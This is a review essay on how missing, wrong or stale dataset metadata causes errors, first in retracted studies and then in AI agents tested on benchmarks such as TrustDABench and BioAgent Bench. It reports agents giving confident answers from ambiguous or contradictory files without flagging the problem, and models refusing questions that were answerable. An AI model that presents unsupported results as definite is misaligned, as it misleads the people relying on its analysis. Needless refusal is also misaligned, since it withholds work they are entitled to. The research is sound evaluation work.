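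The original codes seem to have been correct, so missing metadata did not cause the initial mistake, but the lack of group names in the test output let it go undetected. A longer codebook probably would not have helped, because the people who made the mistake did so in a routine conversion and could easily have looked up the codes. Johns Hopkins responded by adding a check at the start and end of every trial analysis. The program compares the groups in the data with a list that the trial team supplies separately, and a second analyst reviews the match.

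A similar error led to the retraction of a 2024 trial of vaping for quitting smoking. Researchers in China had reported that e-cigarettes worked better than nicotine gum and no worse than a prescription drug. The retraction notice mentions only "significant coding errors that are difficult to rectify" and discrepancies in the calculations. The lead author, Zhao Liu, gave more detail in Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted* (2024). He said the team had put 109 people from the gum group in the e-cigarette group, and vice versa. They discovered the error when they began a second analysis of the same data, and found that correcting it changed the main results.

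Because equal numbers of people were swapped between the groups, the group sizes were still correct, and checking the totals would not have revealed the error. Liu did not explain how the swap happened. A misread code or a badly sorted spreadsheet could have caused it, so we can't tell from this case whether the metadata were at fault.

### A codebook that was wrong, and a code that looked like a quantity

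In another case the documentation itself was the cause. Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin published a paper in 2010 on how personality is related to political attitudes, and related papers followed. Several of these papers reversed the political scale, so attitudes they described as conservative were liberal and vice versa. According to Retraction Watch, the authors corrected three papers and submitted a correction to a fourth. The *Corrigendum to The nature of the relationship between personality traits* attributes the reversal to a "codebook error".

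Outsiders noticed the problem before the authors did. Ludeke, a researcher, found a surprising link between conservatism and a trait called psychoticism in two of the papers, and a journal later alerted the authors to a possible coding error. Reversing a scale changes the sign of its correlations but not their size. The authors argue that this doesn't affect their main conclusion, that personality traits don't cause political attitudes or vice versa.

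These researchers appear to have made the error by relying on their codebook, which was wrong. A correct codebook would very likely have prevented it, so this is the clearest of the cases for better metadata.

Jean Decety and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied religion and generosity in children, using data from several countries, with the countries coded 1, 2, 3 and so on. They reported controlling for country, but their software treated the codes as quantities. In Harvard University's example, Canada (2) counted as twice the United States (1).

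Treating a country code as a quantity can produce a false result. Suppose three countries, coded 1, 2 and 3, have equal numbers of children, who give away an average of 5, 2 and 5 sweets respectively. Within each country, religious and non-religious children are equally generous. If the software treats the code as a quantity, it fits a straight line to these averages. The best line is flat, so the software makes no adjustment for country. If country 2 is the most religious, its children's low average then looks like an effect of religion. The correct method removes this false effect by giving each country its own average and comparing children only with others in the same country.

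Shariff and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *What is the association between religious affiliation and children's altruism?* (2016) and found that religiosity was no longer related to parents' ratings of their children's empathy (p = 0.25) or sensitivity to injustice (p = 0.57). Decety's team retracted the original paper three years later. In their notice, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Authors retract paper claiming religious upbringing is linked to less generosity* (2019), they concede that country was the main predictor of several outcomes but maintain that the title finding, that children in more religious households share less, "remains significant". The article from Harvard goes further and says the findings disappeared.

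Decety called the coding a "stupid mistake". His team knew that the column meant country, so explaining it in a codebook would have told them nothing new. The column identified countries by numbers such as 2, which software can misinterpret as quantities. If it had contained names such as "Canada", a standard statistics program would either have treated them as categories or stopped with an error message.

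Codes for missing data cause similar errors. A retracted study of long COVID in children had several errors, one of which was counting children with missing data as having no symptoms. Retraction Watch's *‘Coding’ errors prompt retraction of paper on long COVID in kids* reports that the corrected rate was 1.4% instead of 0.4%, although this meant only four children instead of one.

It's hard to tell how common such errors are. *Epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* (2024) cites estimates that between 21% and 62% of retractions involve unintentional errors, but these include mistakes of every kind. Retractions also cover only errors that somebody caught and admitted. The vaping study's authors found their error by going back to their data, and other researchers found the country error by rechecking the data behind it. Most datasets are probably never rechecked.

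### Do researchers read the documentation?

Improving documentation won't do much good if people ignore it. There is little direct evidence on how often researchers read a codebook before analysing a dataset, but there is some on whether they follow published advice.

Enrichment analysis needs a *background list* of all the genes the experiment could have detected. If the software compares the results with every known gene, functions that are simply common in the tissue under study look significant. In an example dataset, Bora and colleagues found 207 significant pathways with the right list and another 601 false ones with the wrong list. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in general. Methodologists had published advice on background lists for years. Yet *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (2022), a survey of 186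 articles from 2019, found that 95% of the analyses that needed such a list used an unsuitable one or didn't describe it properly.

Some of the researchers may have used the right list without reporting it, and others may never have seen the guidance. Bora and colleagues blame poor training and supervision, reliance on default settings, and possibly inadequate documentation of the tools. If the documentation did contribute, that would be a reason to improve it.

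The cases suggest that it matters whether people can finish an analysis without looking anything up. An analyst has to read the codebook to learn which end of a 1-to-5 scale on a political questionnaire is conservative, so an error in the codebook spreads to several papers. But people got results from DAVID without ever checking the date of its annotations, and Excel users had no reason to open a manual before it converted their gene names.

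Even a careful reader can't look up knowledge that nobody wrote down. In *Why don't we share data and code?*, Gomes, Pottier and colleagues (2022) therefore advise researchers to include contact details and invite questions. Contact details can also become outdated, because junior researchers lead most projects and often change jobs, and the email address in the file may stop working when they leave.

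## What agents do when descriptions are missing

An agent working alone can't ask a dataset's creator what a column means, but it can query the data as often as needed. In the Data Agent Benchmark, the 104-question test by Ma and colleagues, agents did almost as well without documentation as with it. In other studies, missing descriptions lowered language models' scores by 20 percentage points or more.

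### Removing the documentation

Each dataset comes with two documents. One describes its tables and columns, and the other gives hints that warn about quirks in the data and define specialist terms. The team added many of these quirks on purpose, because public datasets are cleaner than the ones companies use. In data on US government contracts, for example, they swapped look-alike characters such as 0 and O in the contract numbers and wrote amounts as "$1,500,000" in one row and "1.5M" in another.

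Each agent attempted every question five times with both documents, five times with only the description and five times with neither. The table gives the share of correct answers, with each dataset weighted equally.

| Agent | Both documents | Description only | Neither | Extra tool calls per trial with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% | 3.1 |
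| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% | 9.3 |

The agents scored between 2 and 5 percentage points lower when both documents were missing. They compensated by exploring more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, went from about 7 exploratory calls per trial to 14.5.

These averages hide much larger changes in single datasets, some of them in the opposite direction.

| Dataset and agent | Both documents | Description only | Neither |
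|---|---|---|---|
| Krama, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| Krama, GPT-5.5 | 74% | 74% | 68% |
| Music sales, GPT-5.5 | 67% | 27% | 27% |
| Civic projects, GPT-5.5 | 20% | 48% | 52% |

The Krama questions are the closest to scientific work. One asks for the average water temperature at the beach that failed its bacterial tests most often. Without documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct answers fell from 32 to 8 in 50 attempts, while GPT-5.5's fell from 37 to 34. GPT-5.5 must have found most of the missing information in the databases or known it already. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually failed to get it, but the two models also ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the gap.

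The music questions require an agent to recognise that several records refer to the same song. Without the hints, GPT-5.5 fell from 10 correct answers in 15 attempts to 4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 11 to 4. An agent that misses some of a song's records still gets a revenue figure, but a lower one, so the error can easily go unnoticed.

On the civic projects, all three agents did better without the hints. A hint covers a whole dataset even if it matters for only a few of the questions. In another dataset, an agent had the right answer to a question about sales staff, but switched to a wrong one after reading a hint about damaged identifiers that didn't affect the question. Without the hints, it answered that question correctly in two of five attempts.

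Hints also helped agents find problems in the data. Without hints, the agents never discovered the damaged contract numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 22.7 tool calls per trial on that dataset, compared with 48.9 with hints. Ma and colleagues report that the agents then answered wrongly, but the scores are mixed. GPT-5.5's score fell from 50% to 38%, while the other two agents' scores rose slightly.

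Agents still had a good deal of metadata without the description. They could list the tables and read the column names, which were unchanged. Some questions also included rules. In a customer service dataset, a question about handling time comes with a definition that excludes cases transferred to another member of staff, a rule that agents could not have discovered by querying the data. On this dataset, no agent lost more than one percentage point without the two documents, and two agents gained.

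Some questions were also too hard for documentation to help. Even with both documents, no agent answered any question about patents correctly. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the wrong answers from these fully documented runs. It attributed only 11% to the agent choosing the wrong data, and almost all the rest to bad plans and faulty code.

### Unreadable names and unstated rules

*Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro writes SQL database queries when documentation or names are missing. The model received a question and a database schema and had one attempt to write the query, without seeing any data. On Spider, a benchmark of fairly simple databases with clear column names, 92.4% of the queries gave the right result with the schema intact, and 91.7% did with part of the documentation gone but most names still readable. Replacing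 every table and column name with a meaningless code reduced accuracy to 41.7%. On BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases, accuracy without extra hints fell from 47% to 7%.

Nearly all of the Spider queries still ran after the names were removed, because a query that picks the wrong column is still valid SQL. Checking for crashes would therefore have caught almost none of the errors. When the names were removed from BIRD, asking the model several times and trusting the answers it repeated was worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model often wrote the same wrong query again.

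The names may also explain the small effect in the Data Agent Benchmark, because Ma and colleagues left them in the databases. The 91.7% result shows that even a model that couldn't explore the data did well as long as it could read the names.

Readable names aren't always enough. A *semantic layer* describes what the fields in a database mean and how to use them, including formulas and default choices. It can be a program that turns requests into queries or a document for the model to read. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested a semantic layer written as a document of about 9,000 characters. Three models answered questions about a retail company's 25 tables, using a single query for each question and no tools. They received the full schema, which had readable names, with or without the document.

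| Model | Schema only | Schema and document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The last two columns count the questions, out of 99, that a model got right only with the document (gains) and only without it (losses). A few losses would occur by chance even if the document never misled a model, but the gains are far too large to be due to chance. The differences between models are small enough to be due to chance.

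Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which makes semantic layer software, and they deliberately included questions that depend on the dataset's conventions. For a more typical set of questions, a good document might therefore produce a smaller gain than the 17 to 23 points they found. They cite a larger effect in a study by Zargari Marandi and colleagues (2024) at the drug company Bayer. On 60 questions about drug safety data, GPT-4 scored 8.3% with the schema alone and 78.3% with a document explaining the context.

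### What an agent can find out by looking

The disagreement may arise because an agent can look at the data and find what a single-attempt model has to guess. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) gives some support for this, because it compares systems that saw different amounts of data. It used 95 simple questions about tables with clean schemas and 169 about tables with incomplete schemas. All the tables had fewer than 100 rows.

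| System | What the model works from | Clean schema | Incomplete schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole table | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Whole table | 89% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | Whole table | 87% | 62% |
| Basic SQL writer | Schema and a few example values | 75% | 20% |
| XiYan | Schema and retrieved values | 53% | 25% |
| Weaver | SQL results and table contents | 90% | 81% |
| H-STAR | SQL results and table contents | 78% | 85% |

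The basic SQL writer scored 55 points lower on the incomplete tables than on the clean ones, while the models that read the whole table scored 19 to 25 points lower. But the clean tables came from BIRD and the incomplete ones from a different benchmark of real-world tables. The questions therefore differed as well as the schemas, so the drops can't be attributed to schema quality alone.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a properly paired test on a larger set of questions. They merged some columns of the same tables into sentences without removing any information, so a price might appear in a product description instead of in its own column. GPT-4o, which read everything, fell from 45% to 42%. The basic SQL writer fell from 69% to 39%, and XiYan from 70% to 24%.

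Other results suggest that access to the data is not enough. Helwig built a system that studies the values before it writes a query. On the Spider databases without names, 22% of its queries were right, compared with 42% for the model that had seen only the schema. When Helwig gave the system the columns' true meanings, on a larger set of these databases, its score rose from 22% to 47%, so it could use good descriptions but had not produced them itself. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention, without details, an internal test in which an agent with tools and access to equivalent knowledge did no better than a model with only the schema. A study could settle the matter by removing the same metadata from the same model with and without the ability to explore the data, but none of these did.

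The other possible explanation is that some facts can't be recovered from the values at all. Suppose that a column has two possible meanings, m₁ and m₂. By Bayes' rule,

P(m₁ | data) / P(m₂ | data) = [P(data | m₁) / P(data | m₂)] × [P(m₁) / P(m₂)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the two meanings predict the values, and the second compares how plausible the meanings were before anyone saw the data. Suppose a column codes sex as 1 or 2 in a file that also gives heights. If people with code 1 average 178 cm and people with code 2 average 165 cm, the data are much more likely if 1 means male, so the code's meaning is *recoverable*. If both meanings predict the values equally well, the first ratio is 1 and the meaning is *unrecoverable* from the data, because even a million rows would not change how plausible the agent finds each meaning.

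If a trial's data label the groups A and B but don't record which one received the drug, an agent can't infer this from the results unless it assumes that the drug works, which is what the trial was meant to find out.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev's retail data contain both kinds. The last column of this table is inferred from their descriptions of the rules, because they didn't test whether an agent could find the rules.

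| Rule in the document | Likely mistake without it | Could a query reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The workday column contains "WorkDay" or "WeekEnd" | Filtering for "true" finds nothing | Yes, by listing the values |
| The data end on 31 December 2009 | "Last quarter" finds nothing | Yes, by finding the latest date |
| Inventory figures are daily counts of the same stock | Adding them up gives a total about 1,000 times too large | Probably, because each product appears every day |
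| Promotion number 1 means "No Discount" | It counts as a promotion | Probably, if the promotions table names it |
| "Sales" means online sales unless the question says otherwise | The query uses the wrong table | No |
| "Region" means the customer's region, not the shop's | The query groups sales by the wrong place | No |

An agent would probably avoid the first two mistakes because it would see an empty result and check again. With the last two, it would have no such reason to check because both readings give plausible figures. Rumiantsau and Fokeev don't report how many questions depended on each rule, so it's unclear how much of the 17 to 23 points an agent could recover by exploring.

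The same distinction helps explain why the description had a small average effect in the Data Agent Benchmark. The description mostly contained names that an agent could look up, and the questions included some of the rules that an agent could not. The result is good evidence that agents can cope without a list of tables and columns, but weak evidence about how they would handle a laboratory dataset where nobody recorded the unit or which samples were controls.

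### Rebuilding metadata from the values

Helwig's system, Rosetta, tries to write the missing documentation in advance. For each column, it goes through these steps:

1. It samples up to 5,000 values and records their lengths, characters, range, number of distinct values and possible missing-value codes. No language model takes part in this step.
2. It compares this profile with a library of about 26 patterns, such as dates, email addresses and book numbers. Six of the patterns have check digits, which a formula derives from the other digits. Rosetta redoes the calculation to see whether the values are valid.
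3. If no pattern fits, a language model proposes a name, a type and a rule for the format of the values. Rosetta accepts the proposal only if at least 90% of the sampled values follow the rule.
4. A language model uses this evidence to write a description, or replies that it can't tell what the column means.
5. Rosetta stores the result with a record of the evidence and a limit on its confidence. The limit is 0.50 if the model inferred the meaning by itself, 0.85 if the check digits were valid and 1.00 only if a person has approved the description.

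The checks in steps 2 and 3 concern what the values look like. A valid check digit can show that a column contains payment card numbers, but not whether they belong to customers or suppliers. Check digits are also rare in public data. Helwig found valid ones in three of 39,157 columns from public tables.

Helwig tested Rosetta's descriptions by removing the names from 11 BIRD databases and comparing the output with human-written documentation. The score is the share of the documentation's content words that also appear in the system's description, so a correct description in different words scores too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone described 94% of the 680 columns and scored 0.24 on those. Rosetta, using the same model, described 42% and scored 0.33. But on the columns that both described, Rosetta's descriptions were slightly worse. Its higher score came from leaving out many of the columns that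 Gemini described incorrectly.

In a control run, Gemini on its own scored 0.75 at spelling out the full names of fields when it could see the original column names, and 0.07 when it couldn't. Its score for explaining coded values fell only from 0.30 to 0.24 when the column names were hidden. This suggests that Gemini had mostly worked out the full names from the column names, but the meanings of the codes from the values in the data.

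Whole tables were easier to identify. With every name removed, Rosetta correctly identified about three-quarters of 67 tables, recognizing one as a list of racing circuits, for example. Helwig looked for links between tables by finding columns whose values also appear in another table. This found 102 of 103 declared links, but also 655 other candidates. A few of these were real links that nobody had declared, but most were probably coincidences, such as two columns that both contain small whole numbers. Matching values are therefore not enough to show that two columns belong together.

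Helwig also tried the method on a medical database of simulated patients, after removing the table that explains its codes. Rosetta with Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly decoded 128 of 134 diagnosis codes from ICD-9, a published international classification. It declined to decode any of the 44 drug codes, which are arbitrary numbers from a registry. Gemini did just as well without Rosetta. The model could decode the diagnosis codes because it had learned ICD-9 in training, which gave it a strong and correct prior. Helwig acknowledges that this wouldn't work for an organisation's private codes.

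Rosetta also failed to use some information it could apparently recover. When asked how many patients had a cough, it drafted a query that counted all 133 patients, when the right answer was 87. It flagged that the query was missing a filter and asked for confirmation instead of giving the number. According to Helwig, the system left out the filter because it couldn't find the code for cough without the missing table. But the same model could decode nearly all the diagnosis codes when asked directly, so the information was probably available.

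### When the system declines

In the standard version of Rosetta, the language model decides whether to decline to describe a column, following an instruction in its prompt. This worked fairly well with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which described 55% of the columns for which the first two steps had found a pattern and 29% of the others.

When Helwig switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system described 82% of columns instead of 42%, and it was no longer more likely to describe a column when it had evidence. It described a column of footballers' heights as body weights in kilograms. It also tried to decode 43 of the 44 drug codes and got about nine in ten wrong. One wrong answer was a related stomach drug from the same manufacturer, at the right dose, which someone checking the list could easily have accepted.

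Helwig then moved the decision into the program. The new version does not store a description if the first two steps found no pattern, whatever the model writes. It also does not decode registry numbers such as the drug codes. With this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 decoded none of the drug codes and described between 28% and 39% of the columns. The rule removed between 99 and 295 descriptions per model, including some correct ones. The remaining descriptions were better on average for the two Claude models and about the same for Gemini, which had already declined to describe many of the columns it would have got wrong.

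Whether an agent should decline to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In the main Spider test without readable names, Rosetta used a separate scoring rule to decide which questions to answer. It answered 25% of them and was right 75% of the time, or about 19 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 questions. The plain model answered everything, with about 42 right and 58 wrong. Rosetta therefore gave 23 fewer right answers and 52 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −c, Rosetta scores higher when c is above about 0.44 (23/52). A scientist who would publish the number should probably prefer Rosetta, while one who checks every answer anyway might prefer the plain model's guesses.

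## Whether agents notice wrong, stale and ambiguous metadata

An agent can decline to answer only if it notices a problem, and a false, outdated or ambiguous label is harder to notice than an empty field. In the most direct test so far, eight language models working as agents almost never objected when two parts of a file contradicted each other.

### Questions that a file can no longer answer

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, took questions that agents could answer from spreadsheets or CSV files, and damaged the files until no single answer was justified. They made each question as follows:

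1. A language model reads the question, the correct answer and a summary of the files. It proposes a change that would remove or contradict something the answer depends on.
2. A second model edits the files and leaves everything else alone. The wording of the question usually stays the same.
3. A program checks that only the permitted parts have changed. A third model then checks that the original question had one answer and that the damaged version has none.
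4. Human experts vote on the result, and the question stays in the benchmark only if at least 90% of the votes call it valid. About 86% of the candidates survived.

This gave 1,205 unanswerable questions. The agents could run Python and shell commands, as in an ordinary analysis. Another language model graded each final answer against the known reason the question was unanswerable. An agent earned one point for declining or asking for clarification for the right reason, half a point for mentioning the problem but still giving a result, and zero otherwise. The abstention score is the average of these points, shown here next to the share of full refusals.

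| Model | Full refusals, mostly spreadsheets | Full refusals, mostly CSV files | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 20.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9.6% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.0% | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.8% | 9.6% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.3% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 6.0% |

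Even GPT-5.5, with the best score of 24.21%, gave no valid refusal on about two-thirds of the questions.

### Absence and contradiction

The eight models together scored 16.49% on questions from which Shi and colleagues had removed information, and 0.46% on questions where they had planted a contradiction. The models made 2,848 attempts at the 356 contradiction questions, so a score of 0.46% is equivalent to 13 full refusals and no partial ones.

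The contradictions were either two records in a file that give different values for the same fact, which is a defect in the data, or two different columns with the same header, which is a defect in the metadata because renaming one column corrects it. The 0.46% score covers both kinds, but even if all the points came from duplicate headers, the score for those would be only about 0.8%.

The next table shows how often the agents failed to give a valid refusal after each of the seven kinds of damage. It covers only the mostly spreadsheet set, for which Shi and colleagues break down the 3,695 failures by kind. The last column is each kind's failures divided by its attempts.

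| Change | Defect in | Questions | No valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a necessary file | Data | 32 | 65% |
| Remove a necessary column, or ask about one that doesn't exist | Data | 175 | 72% |
| Blank out necessary values | Data | 109 | 78% |
| Remove something needed only in a later step | Data | 60 | 79% |
| Remove sheet names or upper-level headings | Metadata | 16 | 95% |
| Give two columns the same header | Metadata | 92 | 98% |
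| Add a record that contradicts another | Data | 78 | 99% |

The order roughly follows how clearly the software signals each problem. A program that tries to open a missing file or read a missing column normally stops with an error. Blank cells are less obvious, because pandas, the Python library that many agents use for tables, leaves them out when it calculates an average. It also accepts duplicate headers, adding ".1" to the second so that the column names differ. A contradictory record goes into the total like any other. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the questions differ between rows and two of the rows have few questions.

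Both metadata defects are near the bottom of the table, although one of them is missing metadata. One question with that defect asked which shop had the oldest staff in each month, and its workbook originally had ten sheets named January to October. Shi and colleagues merged the sheets into one, which kept all 8,867 rows but lost the months. GPT-5.5 looked for a month column, found none, and used the month of each employee's hiring date instead. The table in its answer ran from July 2017 to October 2025. The answer mentioned the hiring date, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake.

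Agents also sometimes answer when something they need is obviously missing. Qwen3.6 27B had to count the people who appeared in two files. It found that one file was missing and answered 0, but the correct count from the original files was 30. When a staff evaluation file lacked its "Total Score" column, Gemini averaged four component scores because they used the same scale. It reported that 16% of the staff were high performers, when the true figure was at least 58%.

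Of the failures on this set, 74.8% were what Shi and colleagues call silent unsupported answers, which would reach the user as ordinary results. In the others, the agent recognised the problem but overrode it, exhausted its analysis or returned nothing usable.

### Two columns headed "Your Age"

One of the duplicate headers was in a personnel workbook. Column D was headed "Your Age" and column E "Years Since Joining". Shi and colleagues changed the second header to "Your Age" and left every value alone. The question asked for the number of people in four age bands. Qwen3.7-Max went through these steps:

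1. It loaded the workbook, and pandas added ".1" to the second "Your Age".
2. It looked at both columns, which contained plausible ages, years and some free text.
3. It decided that the first column was the age column, and wrote code to clean it.
4. It reported 846 people under 30, 1,430 in their thirties, 2,472 in their forties and 1,935 aged 50 or over.

The agent should have paused after the second step. It could have counted the age bands in both columns, seen that the results were very different, and asked which column was meant. Instead it carefully cleaned a column it had assumed was the right one, and did not mention in its answer that there had been a choice.

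However, column D was the original age column, so the agent chose correctly and its counts may well be right. The values also support the choice, because 29% of the people counted had a value of 50 or more, and very few employees stay with one employer for 50 years. Shi and colleagues reply that plausible values don't show where a column came from. That is a strict standard, since analysts often work out what a column means from its contents. The agent's guess is easier to defend than its failure to mention the duplicate header. A reasonable compromise would have been to give the counts, mention the duplicate header and explain the choice, which would have earned half a point.

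GPT-5.5 made a less defensible choice in the staff evaluation file, where the total score and one of its components were both headed "Total Score". It compared the two columns and noticed that they differed in 399 of 619 rows. It then used the one "explicitly named 'Total Score'", although both had that name in the file and only pandas had given them different names. The average score was about the same either way (3.93 or 3.96), but the share of high performers was 58% with the column GPT-5.5 used and 70% with the other. GPT-5.5 reported 58% as a definite result.

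The benchmark has no human baseline, and careful people would probably fail some of its questions too. One file listed a transaction count for each of 21 suppliers, but the transaction amount for one supplier was blank. Gemini averaged the other 20 amounts, and the benchmark counted that as a failure. Many analysts would do the same, ideally noting that one amount was missing. The low scores on missing values therefore partly reflect strict marking.

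The contradictions are harder to excuse this way. A ledger of kitchen range hoods listed the same model and barcode range twice, with a quantity of 43 in one row and 25 in the other. The correct total was 1,151 if 43 was right and 1,133 if 25 was right. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both rows and reported 1,176, which is wrong in either case.

The language model that judged the answers will have made some mistakes, but it would have to be far less accurate on contradictions than on missing information to produce the gap between 16.49% and 0.46%. A more serious limitation is that the defects are artificial. Shi and colleagues kept only contradictions that nothing in the files could resolve, whereas a real file may have a version number, a date or a note that resolves the contradiction. As in any test with planted defects, the scores also don't measure how often ordinary analyses contain errors.

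### Harmless changes to labels

Agents can usually handle harmless changes to metadata, so a need for labels in an exact form doesn't explain why they miss contradictions. The same benchmark has 1,135 files with changes that don't affect the correct answer. Shi and colleagues gave these files to agents that had already answered the original question correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 9.1% of them, GPT-5.5 on 13.2% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 37.0%. Some of these failures would occur even without the changes, because an agent doesn't always answer the same question in the same way.

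Replacing a header with a synonym was one of the least damaging changes, along with reordering rows or columns. The synonyms had to be strict. "Supplier" and "service provider" would not qualify, because one table could sensibly have a column for each. The agents evidently relied on a header's meaning rather than its exact words. This helps when a label is unusual but correct, but it also lets an agent choose a sensible reading and continue when two columns have the same header.

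The most damaging change for all eight models was adding rows labelled as something other than real observations, such as totals or simulated records. Summing a column that includes its own total, for example, doubles the result. The labels were present and correct, so these errors came from ignoring good metadata.

### Scrambled metadata in a genetics task

In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on each of ten bioinformatics tasks, once with deliberately corrupted input files and once with a decoy file that it should have ignored. The agent recognised the corrupted inputs in seven tasks and used the decoy in two. It was apparently GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, the setup that the paper names for its repeat runs.

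The seven-out-of-ten result is weak evidence about metadata, because nine of the ten corruptions damaged the data. Most were also blatant. In six tasks, for example, about 90% of the letters in some or all of the DNA or RNA sequences became N, meaning "unknown". In at least four of the seven tasks, the agent flagged the problem but continued, sometimes by trying another analysis or downloading new reference files.

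The one task with corrupted metadata was to find the cause of cystic fibrosis in a family of 17 people, including 11 siblings. The disease is recessive, so a child becomes ill only if they inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. The agent therefore has to know which family member is which to find a variant that the affected siblings carry in both copies of the gene and their healthy siblings do not.

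Fa and colleagues scrambled the metadata so that it no longer matched the prompt, which named the three affected siblings. The agent had both versions but continued with the analysis and produced a wrong result. GPT-5.2 had named the same variant in all four repeat runs with intact metadata, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the error.

The agent's system prompt may have contributed, because it instructed the agent to "try to derive" missing or ambiguous inputs with other tools and didn't instruct it to stop or ask. Fa and colleagues believe that a human practitioner would typically see that such inputs were untrustworthy, but they didn't test any practitioners.

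The agent did ignore false metadata in another task, where the decoy was a table of cell markers (the genes that identify each type of cell) with obviously wrong values. But that table was an extra file that the agent did not need to finish the task, while the family metadata were part of the input.

In both decoy errors, the agent chose files by superficial features. In one, it was comparing the genomes of *Micrococcus* bacteria and loaded every file with a certain ending, including an *E. coli* genome. In the other, it used a virus database to identify bacteria. Each task was run only once, so these examples don't give a reliable estimate of how often such errors happen.

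### Descriptions that lag behind the data

A test of stale metadata needs a description that was right for an earlier version of the data. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It took questions and databases from BIRD and added, removed, renamed, split or merged columns and tables. For example, a date of birth might become three columns for year, month and day, while the question stayed the same. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four small open models, all now several generations old.

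Most schema changes had little effect on GPT-4's accuracy, which was 47% with the original schemas and between 45% and 48% after eight of the nine kinds of change that left the question answerable. Accuracy was 68% after the ninth, merging columns, but that was tested on only 44 questions. After training on questions with unaltered schemas, Code Llama, one of the small models, fell from 58% to 40% accuracy when the schema included irrelevant tables. In training it had seen only the tables that each question needed, so it had learned to join every table it was given. Training it on altered schemas as well brought its accuracy with irrelevant tables back to 58%.

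However, the models always received the new schema, so the results show how well they adapt to an accurate description of a changed database, but not whether they would notice an outdated description.

If someone renames a column without updating the codebook, code that uses the old name normally stops with an error, and the agent can list the current columns and try again. A column that keeps its name but changes meaning is more dangerous because the code still runs. Suppose a codebook gives river levels in feet, but the station switched to metres in 2024. An agent with data from both periods could notice that typical readings fell from about 6.6 to about 2.0 overnight. If its file begins in 2025, it can't see the drop and will report a river 2 metres deep as 2 feet deep.

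Zhang and colleagues required new names to keep the meaning of the old ones, so *EvoSchema* leaves out this second kind of change. Yet it is the kind most like the outdated gene annotations that misled biologists, which still returned a normal-looking table. An agent could catch that problem by checking the annotations' date before using them, but it would first have to suspect that they were old.

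### Agents that are asked to look for errors

Agents can find many inconsistencies when that is their job. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAgentBench*, gave agents eight tables of real hospital records with planted errors. The full set has 69 errors:

- 30 impossible values, including misplaced decimal points and units that don't fit the number
- 32 inconsistencies, such as duplicate records that disagree
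- 7 demographic contradictions, where a patient's recorded details conflict with other evidence about the same patient

Most of these defects are in the data, but the wrong unit labels are in the metadata. The demographic contradictions resemble the wrong sex labels in gene activity archives.

There are eight tasks: one for each group of errors, one for all three together, and a harder version of each that doesn't say what kinds of error to look for. To pass, an agent must find every planted error, and at least a tenth of the rows it flags must be real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 passed four tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol three each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 two each, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 one.

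These pass rates understate how well the agents did, because missing a single error counts as failure. On the standard task with all 69 errors, Opus 5.5 found every one. Sonnet 5.5, which had the fewest passes, found 58, or 84%, on the same task. Ten of the 11 it missed were prescriptions with a misplaced decimal point.

Together with the 0.46% in *TrustDABench*, these results suggest that agents can see contradictions but don't look for them, though the studies differ too much to confirm this. Liu and colleagues tested newer models on different errors, and the standard tasks named the kinds of error to look for. Their agents only had to list suspicious rows, whereas those in *TrustDABench* had to refuse a request. A fair test would give the same agent the same damaged file twice, once with only the question and once with an instruction to check the file first.

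Shi and colleagues report that prompts warning about possible defects raised abstention scores significantly, especially for stronger models, though the scores stayed low. This suggests that agents fail partly because they don't look for defects. They may also fail because they answer even after finding one, as GPT-5.5 did after counting 399 mismatched rows. A question such as "What is the mean score?" implies that the user wants a number, and an agent may treat a request for clarification as a failure to do the task.

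More suspicious agents would also raise more false alarms. Opus 5.5 flagged 156 rows to find the 69 errors, some of which involved several rows, and about 32 of the flagged rows did not match any known error. A person could check those quickly. Unnecessary refusals are worse, because the user gets no answer. In *EvoSchema*, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Code Llama to reply that the schema was insufficient when a necessary column or table was missing. It did so in about 84% of such cases, but it also refused about 8% of the original questions, which the schema was sufficient to answer.

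## Errors agents made with real scientific datasets

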